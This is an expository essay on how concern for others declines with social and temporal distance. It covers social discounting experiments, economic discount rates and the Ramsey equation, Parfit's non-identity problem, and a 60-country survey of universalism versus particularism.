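# Social distance and moral concern for future generations

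## Social distance, time and people not yet born

Social distance is how close or remote a person feels to someone else, whether a close relative or a stranger. People generally do more for those they feel closer to. Most people also say they care less about those who will live centuries from now than about those alive today. Psychologists have measured both patterns with experiments and surveys. Economists took up the subject because governments have to compare present costs with benefits that arrive much later, and philosophers because it is not at all obvious that social distance or distance in time is a good reason to care less.

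A woman has $1,000 to give to her brother, to a living stranger abroad, or to a fund that will help a stranger born 200 years from now, and the money would do equal good in each case. The brother and the stranger abroad differ only in social distance, because both are alive and would get the money this year. The living stranger and the one born in 200 years differ in temporal distance, which is how far in the future an outcome, or the person it affects, lies. They may also differ in social distance, because she may feel further from someone who has no name or country yet than from any living foreigner.

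Social distance and distance in time do not always go together. Her own old age may be forty years away, but nothing is socially closer to her, and a grandchild not yet conceived will live later than the living stranger but is probably socially closer to her. Unborn people, or future people, are those who will be born after the decision in question (the term does not refer to fetuses), and most of them are distant both socially and in time. In *The Egoism and Altruism of Intergenerational Behavior*, a review of the psychological research, Wade-Benzoni and Tost (2009) treat choices that affect later generations as a combination of the two distances, and expect the declines in concern that come with each to compound.

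Wade-Benzoni and Tost's definitions need care, however, because they differ from the usual ones. Intergenerational discounting ordinarily means valuing a benefit to later generations less than the same benefit to people alive now. Wade-Benzoni and Tost define it as preferring a smaller benefit for oneself now to a larger one for others in the future. This definition also covers plain selfishness, since someone who keeps money from a future person might have kept it from a living one too. They also count as a "generation" any person or group that holds a role for a while and then hands it on. In one experiment they describe, participants divided $7 between themselves and a person who would take part in the same study later. That person was already alive, and belonged to the future only as a participant in the study.

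### Four things that studies measure

When a researcher reports that people "care less" about someone, the finding may rest on any of four quantities.

One measure of concern for others is how much money a person will give up for them. In *Social Discounting*, Jones and Rachlin (2006) asked participants to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, then measured how much each participant would forgo so that the person at a given place on the list would receive $75. The amount fell as social distance grew, following a hyperbolic curve (steep at first, then flatter). This decline is called social discounting.

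In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed about 3,000 American households and asked many of them to choose between two pollution programmes of equal cost. In a typical question, one programme would save 100 lives now and the other would save 200 lives in 25 years. They varied the numbers to estimate the ratio at which people were indifferent between the programmes. For the median respondent, saving one person today was equivalent to saving six people in 25 years, or 45 people in 100 years.

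Felt obligation is how strongly a person believes she has a duty to help. Survey measures of intergenerational concern capture something similar, but they combine how much a person cares about future generations with whether she believes acting now can help them. A respondent who cares a great deal but thinks nothing will work can therefore score in the middle.

Moral standing is whether, and how much, someone's interests count morally. Psychologists often picture it as a moral circle, the set of beings a person thinks deserve moral concern, drawn as rings around the self. The Moral Expansiveness Scale is a questionnaire on which respondents place people, animals and other entities in one of four rings, scored from 0 to 3.

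A low score on one of these does not imply a low score on another, because the questions involve different stakes. How much money someone gives up depends on what she can afford and on how she weighs herself against others, whereas placing a stranger in the innermost ring costs her nothing. The woman with $1,000 could give all of it to her brother, sincerely put the stranger abroad in the same ring as him, and believe that the duty to help that stranger falls mainly on the stranger's own government. A trade-off between lives involves only strangers and none of her own money, so a person who gives almost nothing away might still treat a life in 2126 as equal to a life today. The distinction between value and duty also appears in moral theory. Greaves (2017) reports in *Discounting for Public Policy* that several authors point out that one can hold future welfare to be just as valuable as present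 welfare without accepting an obligation to maximise the total.

### Why a later benefit may count for less

A person may prefer the earlier of two benefits for any of several reasons. In their review of research on choices over time, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" to cover any reason for caring less about a later outcome, and reserve "time preference" for preferring earlier welfare simply because it is earlier. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, also distinguishes discounting one's own future welfare from discounting that of other people who will be alive in the future. A smoker who gives little thought to her own lungs at seventy bears the consequences herself, unlike a ministry that gives little thought to the lungs of people in 2200.

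For later generations, three reasons matter most, and economists fit two of them into a short formula, the Ramsey equation, which Greaves sets out:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly rate at which a planner should discount future consumption (the goods and services people use), and g is the yearly growth of average consumption per person. The term η measures how fast extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. The rate of pure time preference is δ.

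The product ηg expresses the expectation that later people will be richer. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1, people in 200 years will consume more than fifty times as much as now, and $1,000 given to one of them will do about as much good as $20 given today. The calculation counts everyone's welfare equally, but money adds less to the welfare of richer people. The argument depends on growth continuing and on average consumption being a fair guide to the recipient's. In *Discussion on the Social Rate of Discount*, Karbowski (2016) notes the objection that the people who benefit from investments made by rich countries today may live in poor ones. If the recipients turn out poorer than the givers, the same reasoning implies that a given sum does more good for them.

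Uncertainty is a separate matter. The fund may fail, a later government may spend it, or there may be nobody left to help. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change for the British government included a δ of 0.1% a year, which Greaves points out is an allowance for the risk of extinction rather than a time preference. At that rate, there is about an 82% chance that the beneficiaries will exist in 200 years, so the risk reduces the expected value of the gift by less than a fifth. Gifts to people alive now are uncertain too, since a charity working abroad this year may waste the money.

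Pure time preference means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later, even when the benefit is equally certain and the recipients are equally well off. Those who reject it ask why the value of curing a headache should depend on the year.

Survey answers seldom separate these reasons. In their Washington-area survey, Cropper and colleagues asked respondents who had always chosen to save lives today why they did so. About 31% said that technological progress would provide the means to save people later, which is similar to expecting them to be richer, and 15% said that the future is uncertain. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, perhaps the closest of these reasons to pure time preference. A ratio of 45 lives to one is therefore poor evidence that people think a life in a hundred years is worth one forty-fifth of a life now.

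A preference for the present generation over later ones need not be about time, even if it remains after every correction for wealth and risk. In *Social bias, not time bias*, the philosopher Greene (2024) argues that people with this preference are mostly showing social bias, his term for preferring a benefit because it goes to people who feel socially closer. On this view, when people live matters only because it affects how socially distant they feel.

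Psychology and economics use similar terms for different things, which makes the subject harder to follow. In psychology, "social discounting" concerns social distance. In economics, the "social discount rate" is the yearly rate at which economists reduce future costs and benefits in public decisions, and "social" means only that the rate is society's rather than a private investor's. A government's 3% rate therefore doesn't measure how it weighs siblings against strangers. Greene adds to the risk of confusion by proposing to measure social bias "as a social discount rate" and to use it in place of time preference in economic analysis.

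| Term | What loses value | With what it loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Social discounting | A benefit to another person, measured by what the chooser gives up for it | Social distance |
| Temporal discounting | An outcome, usually the chooser's own reward | Delay |
| Intergenerational discounting | A benefit to later generations, against the same benefit to people alive now | Usually both distances at once |
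| Social discount rate | Costs and benefits in public decisions | Years, for any mix of reasons |
| Pure time preference | Welfare itself | Years alone |

Small differences in the economists' discount rate have very large effects over long periods. Greaves traces the dispute between Stern and the economist William Nordhaus over how much climate action is worth its cost almost entirely to their rates, 1.4% and 5%. Held constant for 200 years, Stern's rate makes a $1,000 benefit worth about $61 today, and Nordhaus's makes it worth about five cents. Experts can also agree on a rate without agreeing on the reasons for it. Drupp and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed over 200 experts, and more than three-quarters found a rate of 2% acceptable, although they disagreed about how to arrive at one.

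### People who will exist anyway, and people who may not

Some unborn people will exist whatever anyone now decides. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands. The same people would have been born if he had checked it, so his laziness is worse for them. Parfit thinks the technician cannot be excused on the grounds that his victims did not exist when he made his choice. Someone who leaves a man-trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later, even though the child was not yet born when he left it there.

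Suppose that a whole community chooses a risky energy policy. Living standards rise a little for two centuries, and then a similar catastrophe follows. A choice on this scale changes whom people marry and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month later is a different child because it grows from a different egg and sperm. The differences spread with each generation. Parfit suggests that after 200 years there may be nobody alive who would have been born whichever policy the community had chosen.

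One of Derek Parfit's smaller cases best shows the non-identity problem. A fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now, and gives him a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, and this one would never have been born. So although it is natural to tell her that waiting would have been better for her child, her decision was not worse for him as long as his life is worth living. Most people still think that she should have waited, but it is hard to say why if she has made nobody worse off except perhaps herself.

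The trouble comes from the thought that "what is bad must be bad for someone", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls the person-affecting intuition. Applied to the energy policy, it implies that there is no objection to the catastrophe on behalf of the people it kills. Parfit rejects that, and tests his view on two medical programmes. One would treat a condition in pregnant women, so that 1,000 children a year are born without a handicap they would otherwise have had. The other would advise women to delay conceiving for two months, so that 1,000 healthy children a year are born in place of 1,000 different children with the same handicap. Only the treatment programme makes any particular child better off. Parfit is inclined to think the two equally worthwhile, though he admits knowing people who disagree.

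Giving up the intuition also causes a problem. If only total welfare counts, whoever enjoys it, then a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that lives very well, a result Parfit found repugnant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers therefore try to keep the intuition and argue that an act can harm or wrong a person without leaving that person worse off. There is no settled solution.

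Much of the research on later generations doesn't consider that policies can change who is born, because its questions treat the beneficiaries as fixed. The survey of pollution programmes took the future victims as given, like the people near the technician's tank. Greaves notes that the standard economic framework also treats population size as fixed. Evaluating a policy that changes how many people are born, or which ones, requires a view about the value of adding people, which a discount rate doesn't provide.

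### Three questions to keep apart

How people actually weigh others is a question of fact, which includes how steeply their giving falls with distance and whether they lean towards universalism or particularism. As measured preferences, universalism means treating strangers and members of one's own groups alike, and particularism means favouring people with whom one has a specific tie.

How people ought to weigh others' interests is an ethical question. Defenders of partiality hold that special ties justify giving some people's interests more weight, and defenders of impartiality deny this. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, is also an ethical position. Greene distinguishes descriptivists, who think the discount rate for later generations should reflect people's actual preferences, from prescriptivists, who think it should come from moral analysis.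 Descriptivism is also a claim about what governments ought to do, so it needs a defence, especially since the people with the most to lose have no voice in the decision in the setting Wade-Benzoni and Tost describe.

Answering either question does not settle how an AI system acting for people should weigh the interests of others. The woman with $1,000 may be right to favour her brother because he is her brother, but an AI system that advises her has no family ties of its own. It could act on her ties, as a lawyer does for a client. But the same system may also advise a ministry whose decisions will affect people in 2200. Somebody has to decide whether it should then follow the preferences of the officials who use it, the preferences of the living public, or a standard that gives weight to people who cannot yet instruct anyone.

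## How generosity falls with social distance

Much of what psychologists know about how people weigh others at different social distances comes from the social discounting task, which Jones and Rachlin introduced in *Social Discounting*. They had people rank others by closeness instead of rating them, because what one person calls "very close" another may call "fairly close".

### The task and its formula

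The participant imagines her list of 100 people and does not have to write it down. In the version that Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) used in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists*, number 1 is her closest friend or relative, and number 100 is someone she might recognise and run into but not know by name.

The experimenter then picks a place on the list, N, and offers her a series of choices. Typically she first chooses between $85 for herself and $75 for person N. The sum for herself then drops in steps of $10 to $5, while person N's stays at $75. Most people keep the larger sums and give up the smaller ones. If she keeps $75 but gives up $65, the experimenter sets her switching point at the midpoint, $70, and treats that as the most she would forgo for person N to have $75. She makes nine such choices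 for each of seven places on the list (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100), or 63 in all.

The hyperbola that describes the switching points has this formula:

v = V/(1 + kN)

Here v is the amount she gives up for person N, V is the value of v at a distance of zero, and k sets how fast v falls. If k is 0.05, a round figure for illustration, the denominator at N = 1 is 1.05, so v is about 95% of V. At N = 20 the denominator is 2 and v is 50% of V, and at N = 100 it is 6 and v is about 17%. If V is $75, she would forgo about $71 for the closest person on her list, $37.50 for the 20th and $12.50 for the 100th. The amount falls more over the first 20 places than over the next 80.

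The value halves at N = 1/k. In *Social discounting and anti-/pro-sociality*, a preprint that pools earlier experiments, the average logarithm of k was −2.37. If this is a natural logarithm, it corresponds to a k of about 0.09, and the value has halved by the 11th person. According to *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses*, Jones and Rachlin found that the hyperbola fitted their data better than an exponential curve, on which the value falls by the same proportion with every place.

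Some people are more generous than the formula predicts. They would rather person 1 got $75 than get $80 themselves, even though they could take the $80 and hand it over. Perhaps they want to show how close they are to that person, or don't want the trouble of passing the money on. But in *Social discounting of pain*, people showed the same extreme generosity towards those closest to them when the choice involved pain. People can't take a less painful outcome and then hand it over, as they could with money, so the trouble of a transfer can't be the whole explanation.

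### Whether imaginary money matters

Participants seldom receive or lose any of the money, so a generous answer costs them nothing, and they may want the experimenter to think well of them. To see whether this matters, Locey, Jones and Rachlin (2011) compared real and hypothetical rewards in *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting*. A hyperbola described the results well, and discount rates did not differ significantly between the two. They concede that this does not prove there is no difference. The preprint's pooled analysis also found no evidence of one.

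The objection weakens the estimates of the amounts more than the estimates of the steepness. If a participant exaggerates all her gifts by a fifth, V rises by a fifth and k doesn't change. The curve comes out too flat only if she exaggerates more for strangers than for friends, which is possible, since kindness to strangers looks more impressive. Even the experiments with real money involve small sums, so they are weak evidence about what anyone would do with a month's pay.

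### Relatives at the same distance

The formula uses only one fact about the other person, her place on the list. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection predicts greater altruism towards those who share more of one's genes, but relatives also tend to be the people one feels closest to, so closeness alone might explain why they get more. To test this, Rachlin and Jones (2008), in *Altruism Among Relatives and Non-Relatives*, asked undergraduates how much of a hypothetical reward they would forgo for people at various social distances, some of them relatives. At the same social distance, the students were willing to forgo significantly more for relatives than for others.

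So if the woman with $1,000 feels as close to her best friend as to her brother, she will probably still do more for her brother. People help family partly because of the family tie itself, or a duty they attach to it, and a measure of felt closeness doesn't capture that part.

Studies in other countries broadly agree. In *Putting a premium on altruism*, an experiment with South African university students, participants favoured parents, siblings and other close kin over more distant relatives, but did not distinguish significantly among the more distant ones. That comparison doesn't hold closeness constant, so it is weaker evidence than Rachlin and Jones's. In *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, Chinese students gave more than French students to family members at close distances, while the two groups gave similar amounts to people outside the family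 at every distance. Looking only at the overall curves could therefore make the Chinese students' greater generosity to family look like steeper discounting of strangers.

### Villages where closeness made no difference

Jones and Rachlin developed the task with American undergraduates, and most later researchers also studied students. Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, reviewed 21 publications that used a comparable procedure. Of the 43 groups of participants, 40 came from the United States, consisted of university students, or both. Dozens of successful repetitions had therefore shown that the result was reliable among Americans and students, but they provided very little evidence about anyone else.

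Tiokhin and colleagues ran the task with 200 people in four villages in north-western Bangladesh, 44 in a rural settlement in West Sumatra, Indonesia, and, for comparison, 40 American undergraduates. A paper questionnaire about an imaginary list would have made little sense to villagers with limited schooling. In *Learning from failures of protocol in cross-cultural research*, Hruschka, Munira and colleagues (2018) attribute such problems to researchers having refined most of their methods on highly educated people. In the new version, participants listed 20 real people from outside their own household and ranked them by closeness. For each of five of these people, they made six choices between an amount for themselves, which varied, and a fixed amount for the other person. They made each choice behind a screen by putting one of two paper tickets into a lottery bucket. At the end, the experimenters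 drew one ticket and paid it out. The stakes were worth between half a day's and a full day's wage, and were paid in rice in Bangladesh.

With need and kinship held constant, the American students' sharing score showed the usual decline, from about 0.7 for the closest person to about 0.4 for the 20th. In Bangladesh and Indonesia the score hardly changed, and neither slope differed significantly from zero. In all three places, participants gave more to people they considered needier than themselves than to people they considered better off.

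A curve can be flat because people give equally to everyone or because they give nothing to anyone. In Bangladesh, 160 of the 200 participants gave nothing. The result held when Tiokhin and colleagues left those participants out, but Indonesia is better evidence of impartial generosity, because people there gave almost as readily as the American students. In all of these studies, k describes only how giving changes with distance, so the model in *Social discounting of pain* has a second parameter for how altruistic someone is at any distance.

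The method also calls for caution. Among those who gave anything, 80% of the Bangladeshis and all of the Indonesians switched back and forth between keeping and giving, so they had no single switching point, and Tiokhin and colleagues had to average their choices. These participants may have treated the choices as instalments of one gift. The rule about households probably also excluded different people in different places. An American student who has left home can list her parents, but a villager who lives with his parents, wife and children can't list any of them. Leaving out close family could flatten the slope, but it seems less likely to remove it altogether, since participants in all three places reported feeling less close to the people further down their lists, and the samples were large enough to detect an effect less than half the size of the American one.

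Tiokhin and colleagues can only speculate about the cause, but participants' explanations of their choices offer a clue. Most people in every place mentioned the recipient's need. Most Americans also mentioned their relationship with the recipient, compared with 45% of the Indonesians and 15% of the Bangladeshis. In informal interviews, Bangladeshi villagers said that people frown on a gift to someone who does not need it, because it signals superiority. In Indonesia, people are expected to share a windfall, especially with the needy. Social discounting may therefore depend on treating a gift as an expression of personal feeling, as many American students seem to do.

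The decline also appears outside the West. In *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future*, social distance had a clear effect among people in Hunan in China and among the Turkana of Kenya, as well as in St. Louis. The pooled preprint found no evidence that discounting varies with how individualist a country is. It did find less discounting where relational mobility is higher, meaning that people can more easily form new relationships and leave old ones, although that result only just reached statistical significance. The contrast that matters may be between students and poor farmers rather than between countries. Social discounting is common, but two village studies show that it is not universal.

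### People who give a kidney to a stranger

If k measures something real, it should be low among people who have made large sacrifices for strangers. Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues gave the task to 21 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and to 39 controls. The donors would sacrifice as much for the 100th person on their lists as the controls would for the 20th (Georgetown University, 2017). If V was the same for both groups, the donors' k was about a fifth of the controls'. For example, if k was 0.01 for donors and 0.05 for controls, donors would sacrifice half of V for the 100th person, compared with a sixth for controls.

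Donors might give more to strangers because they feel closer to them, or because they care more about strangers' welfare despite feeling just as distant from them as other people do. To find out which, Vekaria and colleagues asked participants to place figures representing relatives, friends, neighbours and others on a screen, at varying distances from a figure representing themselves. In a commentary on the study, Kalenscher (2017) reports virtually no difference between where donors and controls placed the figures. Donors felt no closer to strangers than controls did, but they valued strangers' welfare more.

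This result means that feeling remote from people does not determine how much someone does for them, and that someone could come to care more about strangers without first feeling close to them. But Kalenscher points out two weaknesses in the evidence. Although the donors had actually given kidneys, the money in the experiment was hypothetical. The donors also presumably knew that they were being studied for their altruism, so they may have given the answers they thought appropriate.

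Rhoads, Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues later gave the task to 217 people from six groups of unusual altruists and to 58 controls. After adjustment for age and sex, four groups discounted less than the controls: liver donors, people who had given a kidney to a stranger, people who had given a kidney to someone they chose, and humanitarian aid workers. For those who gave a kidney to a stranger, the estimated difference in the natural log of k was −1.33, so their k was about a quarter of the controls'. This is close to the earlier result, but both come from the same laboratory. Bone marrow donors and people who had risked their lives in rescues did not differ significantly from the controls, though the estimates for both groups were in the same direction, so they may also discount less.

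Among ordinary people, the task predicts helpful behaviour much less well. In the pooled preprint, the correlation between social discounting and various kinds of helpful behaviour was −0.23, so how steeply people discount accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that behaviour. That is useful for comparing groups but not for predicting what one person will do.

The length of the task has been another obstacle to its use in large surveys. Amormino, Graue and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the Social Discounting Task*, cut the 63 choices to seven items and tested the short form in two preregistered studies with 993 participants. Answers to the short form followed a similar hyperbola and correlated with the full task at 0.67 and 0.69. The two versions therefore share a little under half of their variation, which is respectable for a ninth of the questions, but a person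 who discounts steeply on one version may look average on the other. Both versions correlated at 0.17 with a measure of how strongly people identify with all of humanity. This link is positive, as expected, but surprisingly small if the task captures concern for strangers in general.

### From 100 acquaintances to 8 billion people

The list stops at 100, but the formula can also be calculated for N = 8 billion, roughly the world's population. With k at 0.05, the denominator becomes roughly 400 million, and the last person in the world gets a weight of about 2.5 billionths. If V is $75, the participant would give up about a fifty-thousandth of a cent for that person to receive $75. She would not give up even one cent for anyone beyond roughly the 150,000th place.

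The discounting formula is a poor guide to how kidney donors treat distant strangers. Even with a k of 0.01, it implies that a donor would value the person in last place on her list at about one eighty-millionth of V. Yet a donor who gives a kidney to a stranger undergoes surgery for someone who is probably millions of places down her list.

The extrapolated number also depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. The comparison below shows the hyperbola and an exponential curve that also reaches 50% at the 20th person.

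| Place on the list | Hyperbola (k = 0.05) | Exponential (halves every 20 places) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 17% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 2% | About one part in a quadrillion |
| 8 billion | 2.5 billionths | Zero for any practical purpose |

Experimenters can tell the two curves apart at the 100th person, but they have no observations beyond that, where the curves have very different moral implications. On the hyperbola, the weights of the nearest 100 people add up to about 35 times V and those of everyone else to about 360 times V, so strangers together count for about ten times as much as friends and family. On the exponential, the nearest 100 outweigh the rest of humanity by about thirty to one. Even within the list of 100, other curves fitted the data from Chinese and French students better than the simple hyperbola did.

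A deeper problem is that N means different things in different studies. For Rhoads and colleagues' participants, person 100 is a familiar face. In *Gender-Specific Effects of Cognitive Load on Social Discounting*, by another group, person 100 is a stranger the participant might have met at random on the street, and person 50 is someone whose name the participant may not know. This second scale runs from the closest person to any stranger instead of counting people, so every stranger in the world could reasonably stand at 100, with a weight of 17%. That is about 67 million times the weight the same person gets if N is a true rank.

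Treating N as a true rank also means that if the world's population doubled, the weight of the person in last place would halve, even though neither that person nor the participant's feelings had changed. Nobody feels differently about the four billionth person and the five billionth. People probably stop distinguishing between individuals somewhere beyond their acquaintances, and treat the rest as strangers or as members of large groups, such as fellow citizens and foreigners. Experimenters measure preferences between such groups by having people divide money between them. The figure of 2.5 billionths is better read as evidence of a problem with the formula than as an estimate of how much anyone cares about the person in last place.

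An unborn person has no place on the list, because the participant ranks the people closest to her and cannot recognise, name or run into somebody who will be born in 2200. One could put that person behind everyone now alive, for a weight of less than 2.5 billionths, or at 100 with the other strangers, for a weight of 17%. A hoped-for grandchild might even rank near the top. The formula can't determine which position is right, because the participant has to supply N. The task also doesn't show whether the wait would lower the value further, since all its recipients are alive and the choices don't vary when they would get the money.

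## Universalism and particularism as measured preferences

When people have to give up their own money, as in the social discounting task, their answers depend both on how generous they are and on how evenly they spread what they give. Economists who study universalism and particularism separate generosity from evenness by having people divide money they can't keep.

The largest study of this kind, *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025), analysed answers from about 64,000 people in 60 countries that together have 85% of the world's population. Gallup surveyed nationally representative samples in 2020 and early 2021, nearly always by telephone.

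### Dividing money between two other people

Interviewers asked respondents to suppose that they had earned $1,000 but had to divide all of it between two other people who had the same standard of living. (The sum was in local currency and adjusted for national income.) One was a random stranger from the respondent's own country. The other was a family member, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion as the respondent, or someone of the same ethnic background. Each respondent answered two of these five versions of the question, chosen at random. Everyone then divided another $1,000 between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

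The universalism score is the percentage of the money that goes to the more distant person. Suppose a respondent gives a stranger 20% when the other person is a family member and 40% when the other person shares her religion. Her domestic score is the average, 30. If she splits the money equally between a compatriot and a foreigner, her foreign score is 50, and her composite score is the average of the domestic and foreign scores, 40. A score of 0 means that the closer person always gets everything, and 50 usually means equal treatment.

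Cappelen and colleagues interpret the score with a simple model, in which a person gives her own welfare a weight of 1 and other people's welfare smaller weights. If money loses value at the rate that η = 1 describes in the Ramsey equation, the stranger's share is

s = α_S / (α_G + α_S)

where α_S is the weight on the stranger's welfare and α_G the weight on the closer person's. If both weights double, the share does not change, so the score is independent of how generous someone is overall.

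For example, suppose Maria, Tom and Joan each have $1,600 to divide among a friend, a stranger and themselves, and then answer the survey question about a friend.

| | Weight on friend | Weight on stranger | Gift to friend | Gift to stranger | Score on the survey question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.3 | 0.3 | $300 | $300 | 50 |
| Tom | 0.5 | 0.1 | $500 | $100 | 17 |
| Joan | 0.03 | 0.03 | $45 | $45 | 50 |

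Maria and Tom are equally generous, since each gives away $600 and keeps $1,000, but only Maria is a universalist. Joan keeps almost everything and gets the same universalism score as Maria, so a high score is not evidence that someone does much for strangers.

Scores between 0 and 50 also depend on how quickly people think each extra dollar loses value as a person receives more. If η were 2, Tom would give the stranger about $309 of the $1,000 rather than $167, with the same weights. Only equal weights produce an equal split whatever η is, so a score of 50 is easier to interpret than a score of 17 or 31.

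### Differences within and between countries

The average score was 37, so the closer person typically got $630 of every $1,000. About 26% of respondents split the money equally every time, while 17% gave the more distant person a fifth of it or less. People favoured family most in 55 of the 60 countries. They favoured people of their own religion or ethnic background much less, but they favoured compatriots over foreigners fairly strongly, even though a random compatriot is a stranger too.

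National averages ran from about 26 in China, India and Israel to 46 in Ethiopia. Despite these large differences, country of residence accounts for only 8.4% of the variation between individuals. Some of the remaining variation comes from which questions people were asked rather than from real disagreement. Each respondent answered only two of the five domestic questions, so someone asked about family and friends will look less universalist than someone with the same views who was asked about religion and ethnicity.

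Universalism is not particular to rich Western countries, contrary to what some cultural psychologists had supposed. Richer countries had slightly lower scores, though the correlation (−0.24) fell just short of statistical significance and came entirely from the domestic questions. Western Europeans were particularly even-handed between compatriots and foreigners, whereas people in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East were more even-handed among people in their own country.

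Indonesia had the tenth-lowest average and Bangladesh the eighteenth-lowest, both well below the United States. This seems to conflict with the village experiments, in which Indonesians and Bangladeshis favoured close people less than American students did. But the villagers ranked people they knew, while survey respondents were asked about a random stranger from anywhere in the country. Villagers could share evenly among themselves and still favour each other over outsiders. The villages may also not be typical of their countries.

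Individual characteristics had modest effects. 80-year-olds scored 4.7 points lower on universalism than 20-year-olds, but because the survey took place only once, it can't show whether people become less universalist with age or whether younger generations hold different views. Men scored about 2 points lower than women. Respondents who belonged to a religious denomination scored 1.2 points lower on average than those who didn't, and the gap was wider in rich Western countries. Yet countries with a larger share of Christians had higher scores, so a pattern between countries need not hold between the people in them. People who had a degree or lived in a city scored higher in rich Western countries but lower in poorer countries.

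### Politics, trust and democracy

Universalists were more likely to hold views that people in the West usually associate with the left. They were more in favour of reducing inequality, helping the poor abroad and admitting immigrants, and less in favour of a strong military. The domestic and foreign parts of the score predicted different opinions, which is good evidence that they measure different things. Support for reducing inequality at home rose with domestic universalism but not with foreign universalism, while support for helping the global poor depended mostly on the foreign score.

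However, the associations were small. A rise in the composite score from 0 to 50 was associated with a shift of 0.06 to 0.17 points on a four-point agreement scale. The associations were about twice as strong in rich Western countries as in other rich countries, and in poorer countries most were not statistically significant. Perhaps Western politicians argue more about who belongs to "us", or perhaps people elsewhere base their political opinions on other considerations.

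The score was more strongly related to trust. Researchers measure a country's radius of trust by comparing how much people trust family, neighbours and acquaintances with how much they trust foreigners, people of other religions and people they meet for the first time. The gap was smaller in more universalist countries, with a correlation of −0.41, or −0.64 among countries of similar income. Cappelen and colleagues think that people trust strangers more where strangers treat one another well. Trust could also affect universalism, since people who have learned that strangers cheat may want to give them less.

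The evidence on democracy is more tentative. Within each country, Cappelen and colleagues compared age groups that had spent different amounts of their lives under democratic government. Each additional point of lifetime democracy, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with 0.38 points more universalism, so the difference between a life under full autocracy and one under full democracy would be only about 4 points. Among 2,741 migrants, those from more democratic countries also had higher domestic scores than others living in the same country, but not higher foreign scores. However, migrants are self-selected and may have left because they disliked how their societies worked.

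The age comparison also depends on a correction to the data. In 11% of the decisions, respondents gave less to the closer person than to the more distant one. Many of these respondents were probably confused, or had their answers recorded the wrong way round. The evidence is that, among people who gave strangers more than half, those who gave more were less likely to say they had recently helped a stranger. Cappelen and colleagues therefore reversed the answers of 6.8% of respondents. The correction barely changed most of the findings, but without it the result for age groups was not statistically significant.

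### Whether the scores reflect moral views

A low score might mean that someone thinks it right to favour her own people, or that she favours them although she thinks it wrong. To distinguish these, Cappelen and colleagues asked half of the respondents instead how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right. If people thought their favouritism was wrong, this half should have given strangers noticeably more, but they gave only 0.6 percentage points more.

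Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2022) concluded in *Moral Universalism*, an earlier version of the study, that the variation "almost entirely reflects" differences in moral views. In the published paper, they say more cautiously that moral considerations are the main reason people depart from equal division, but not the only one.

The more careful claim is better, but even it may be slightly too strong. The comparison is between the averages of two groups, each of which answered only one version. If being asked about morality led some people to give more to strangers and others to give more to their families, the two changes could cancel out. The money was also hypothetical in both versions, so respondents did not have to choose between their principles and the welfare of a real relative. People who had never thought about the question may have assumed that whatever they would do was right.

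The differences in scores could have other explanations. Some people might favour their friends because they think their friends are better people. Cappelen and colleagues checked this by telling some respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good, which made no significant difference. The survey doesn't rule out that respondents favoured a neighbour over an unknown compatriot because only the neighbour could repay them. Respondents may also have wanted to impress the interviewer, and the wish to appear fair to strangers may be stronger in some countries than in others.

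The answers are somewhat related to behaviour. People who split the money equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to say they had helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave strangers nothing. Earlier research in the United States found that answers to similar questions matched choices made with real money, and that universalists gave more to national and international charities and less to local ones.

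Countries also tend to be less universalist if their people descend from societies that had tight extended families or relied heavily on irrigation. One theory is that favouring one's own group made sense where people farmed and traded mainly with relatives and neighbours. Even if this theory is right, it would not establish whether people's preference today is a moral conviction or a prejudice, because either can have an economic origin.

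### Bias, or a view about loyalty and duty

Researchers describe very similar behaviour in different terms. Law, Campbell and Gaesser (2022), in *Biased Benevolence*, treat the tendency to help close people first as a bias, while McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, treat it as a response to special obligations. If this particularism is a bias in the ordinary sense, we would expect people to be inclined to correct it when they think about what is right, and to admire others who overcome it. If it is a view about duty, we would expect them to stand by it and to disapprove of people who neglect their families.

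*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies, most of them with visitors to a psychology website. Among about 14,000 people, conservatives identified more with their country than liberals did (a correlation of 0.28), and liberals identified more with all of humanity (0.34). Conservatives also reported more love for family and liberals more love for friends, but those correlations were only about 0.07.

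Waytz and colleagues use "universalist" for someone whose concern leans towards larger and looser groups, whereas the survey of 60 countries uses it for someone who treats near and distant people alike. Waytz and colleagues also treat friends as a more "universalist" group than family, which they acknowledge is questionable because some people feel closer to their friends.

In one study, about 130 participants divided a fixed number of "moral units" among 16 rings, which ran from immediate family to all things in existence. Conservatives gave a larger share to humans, while liberals divided their units more equally between humans and nonhumans. Participants also said how they would ideally divide the units, and the political difference was similar (a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.32 for their actual division). Neither side seemed to regard its pattern as a failing, which fits the view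 that these are moral positions.

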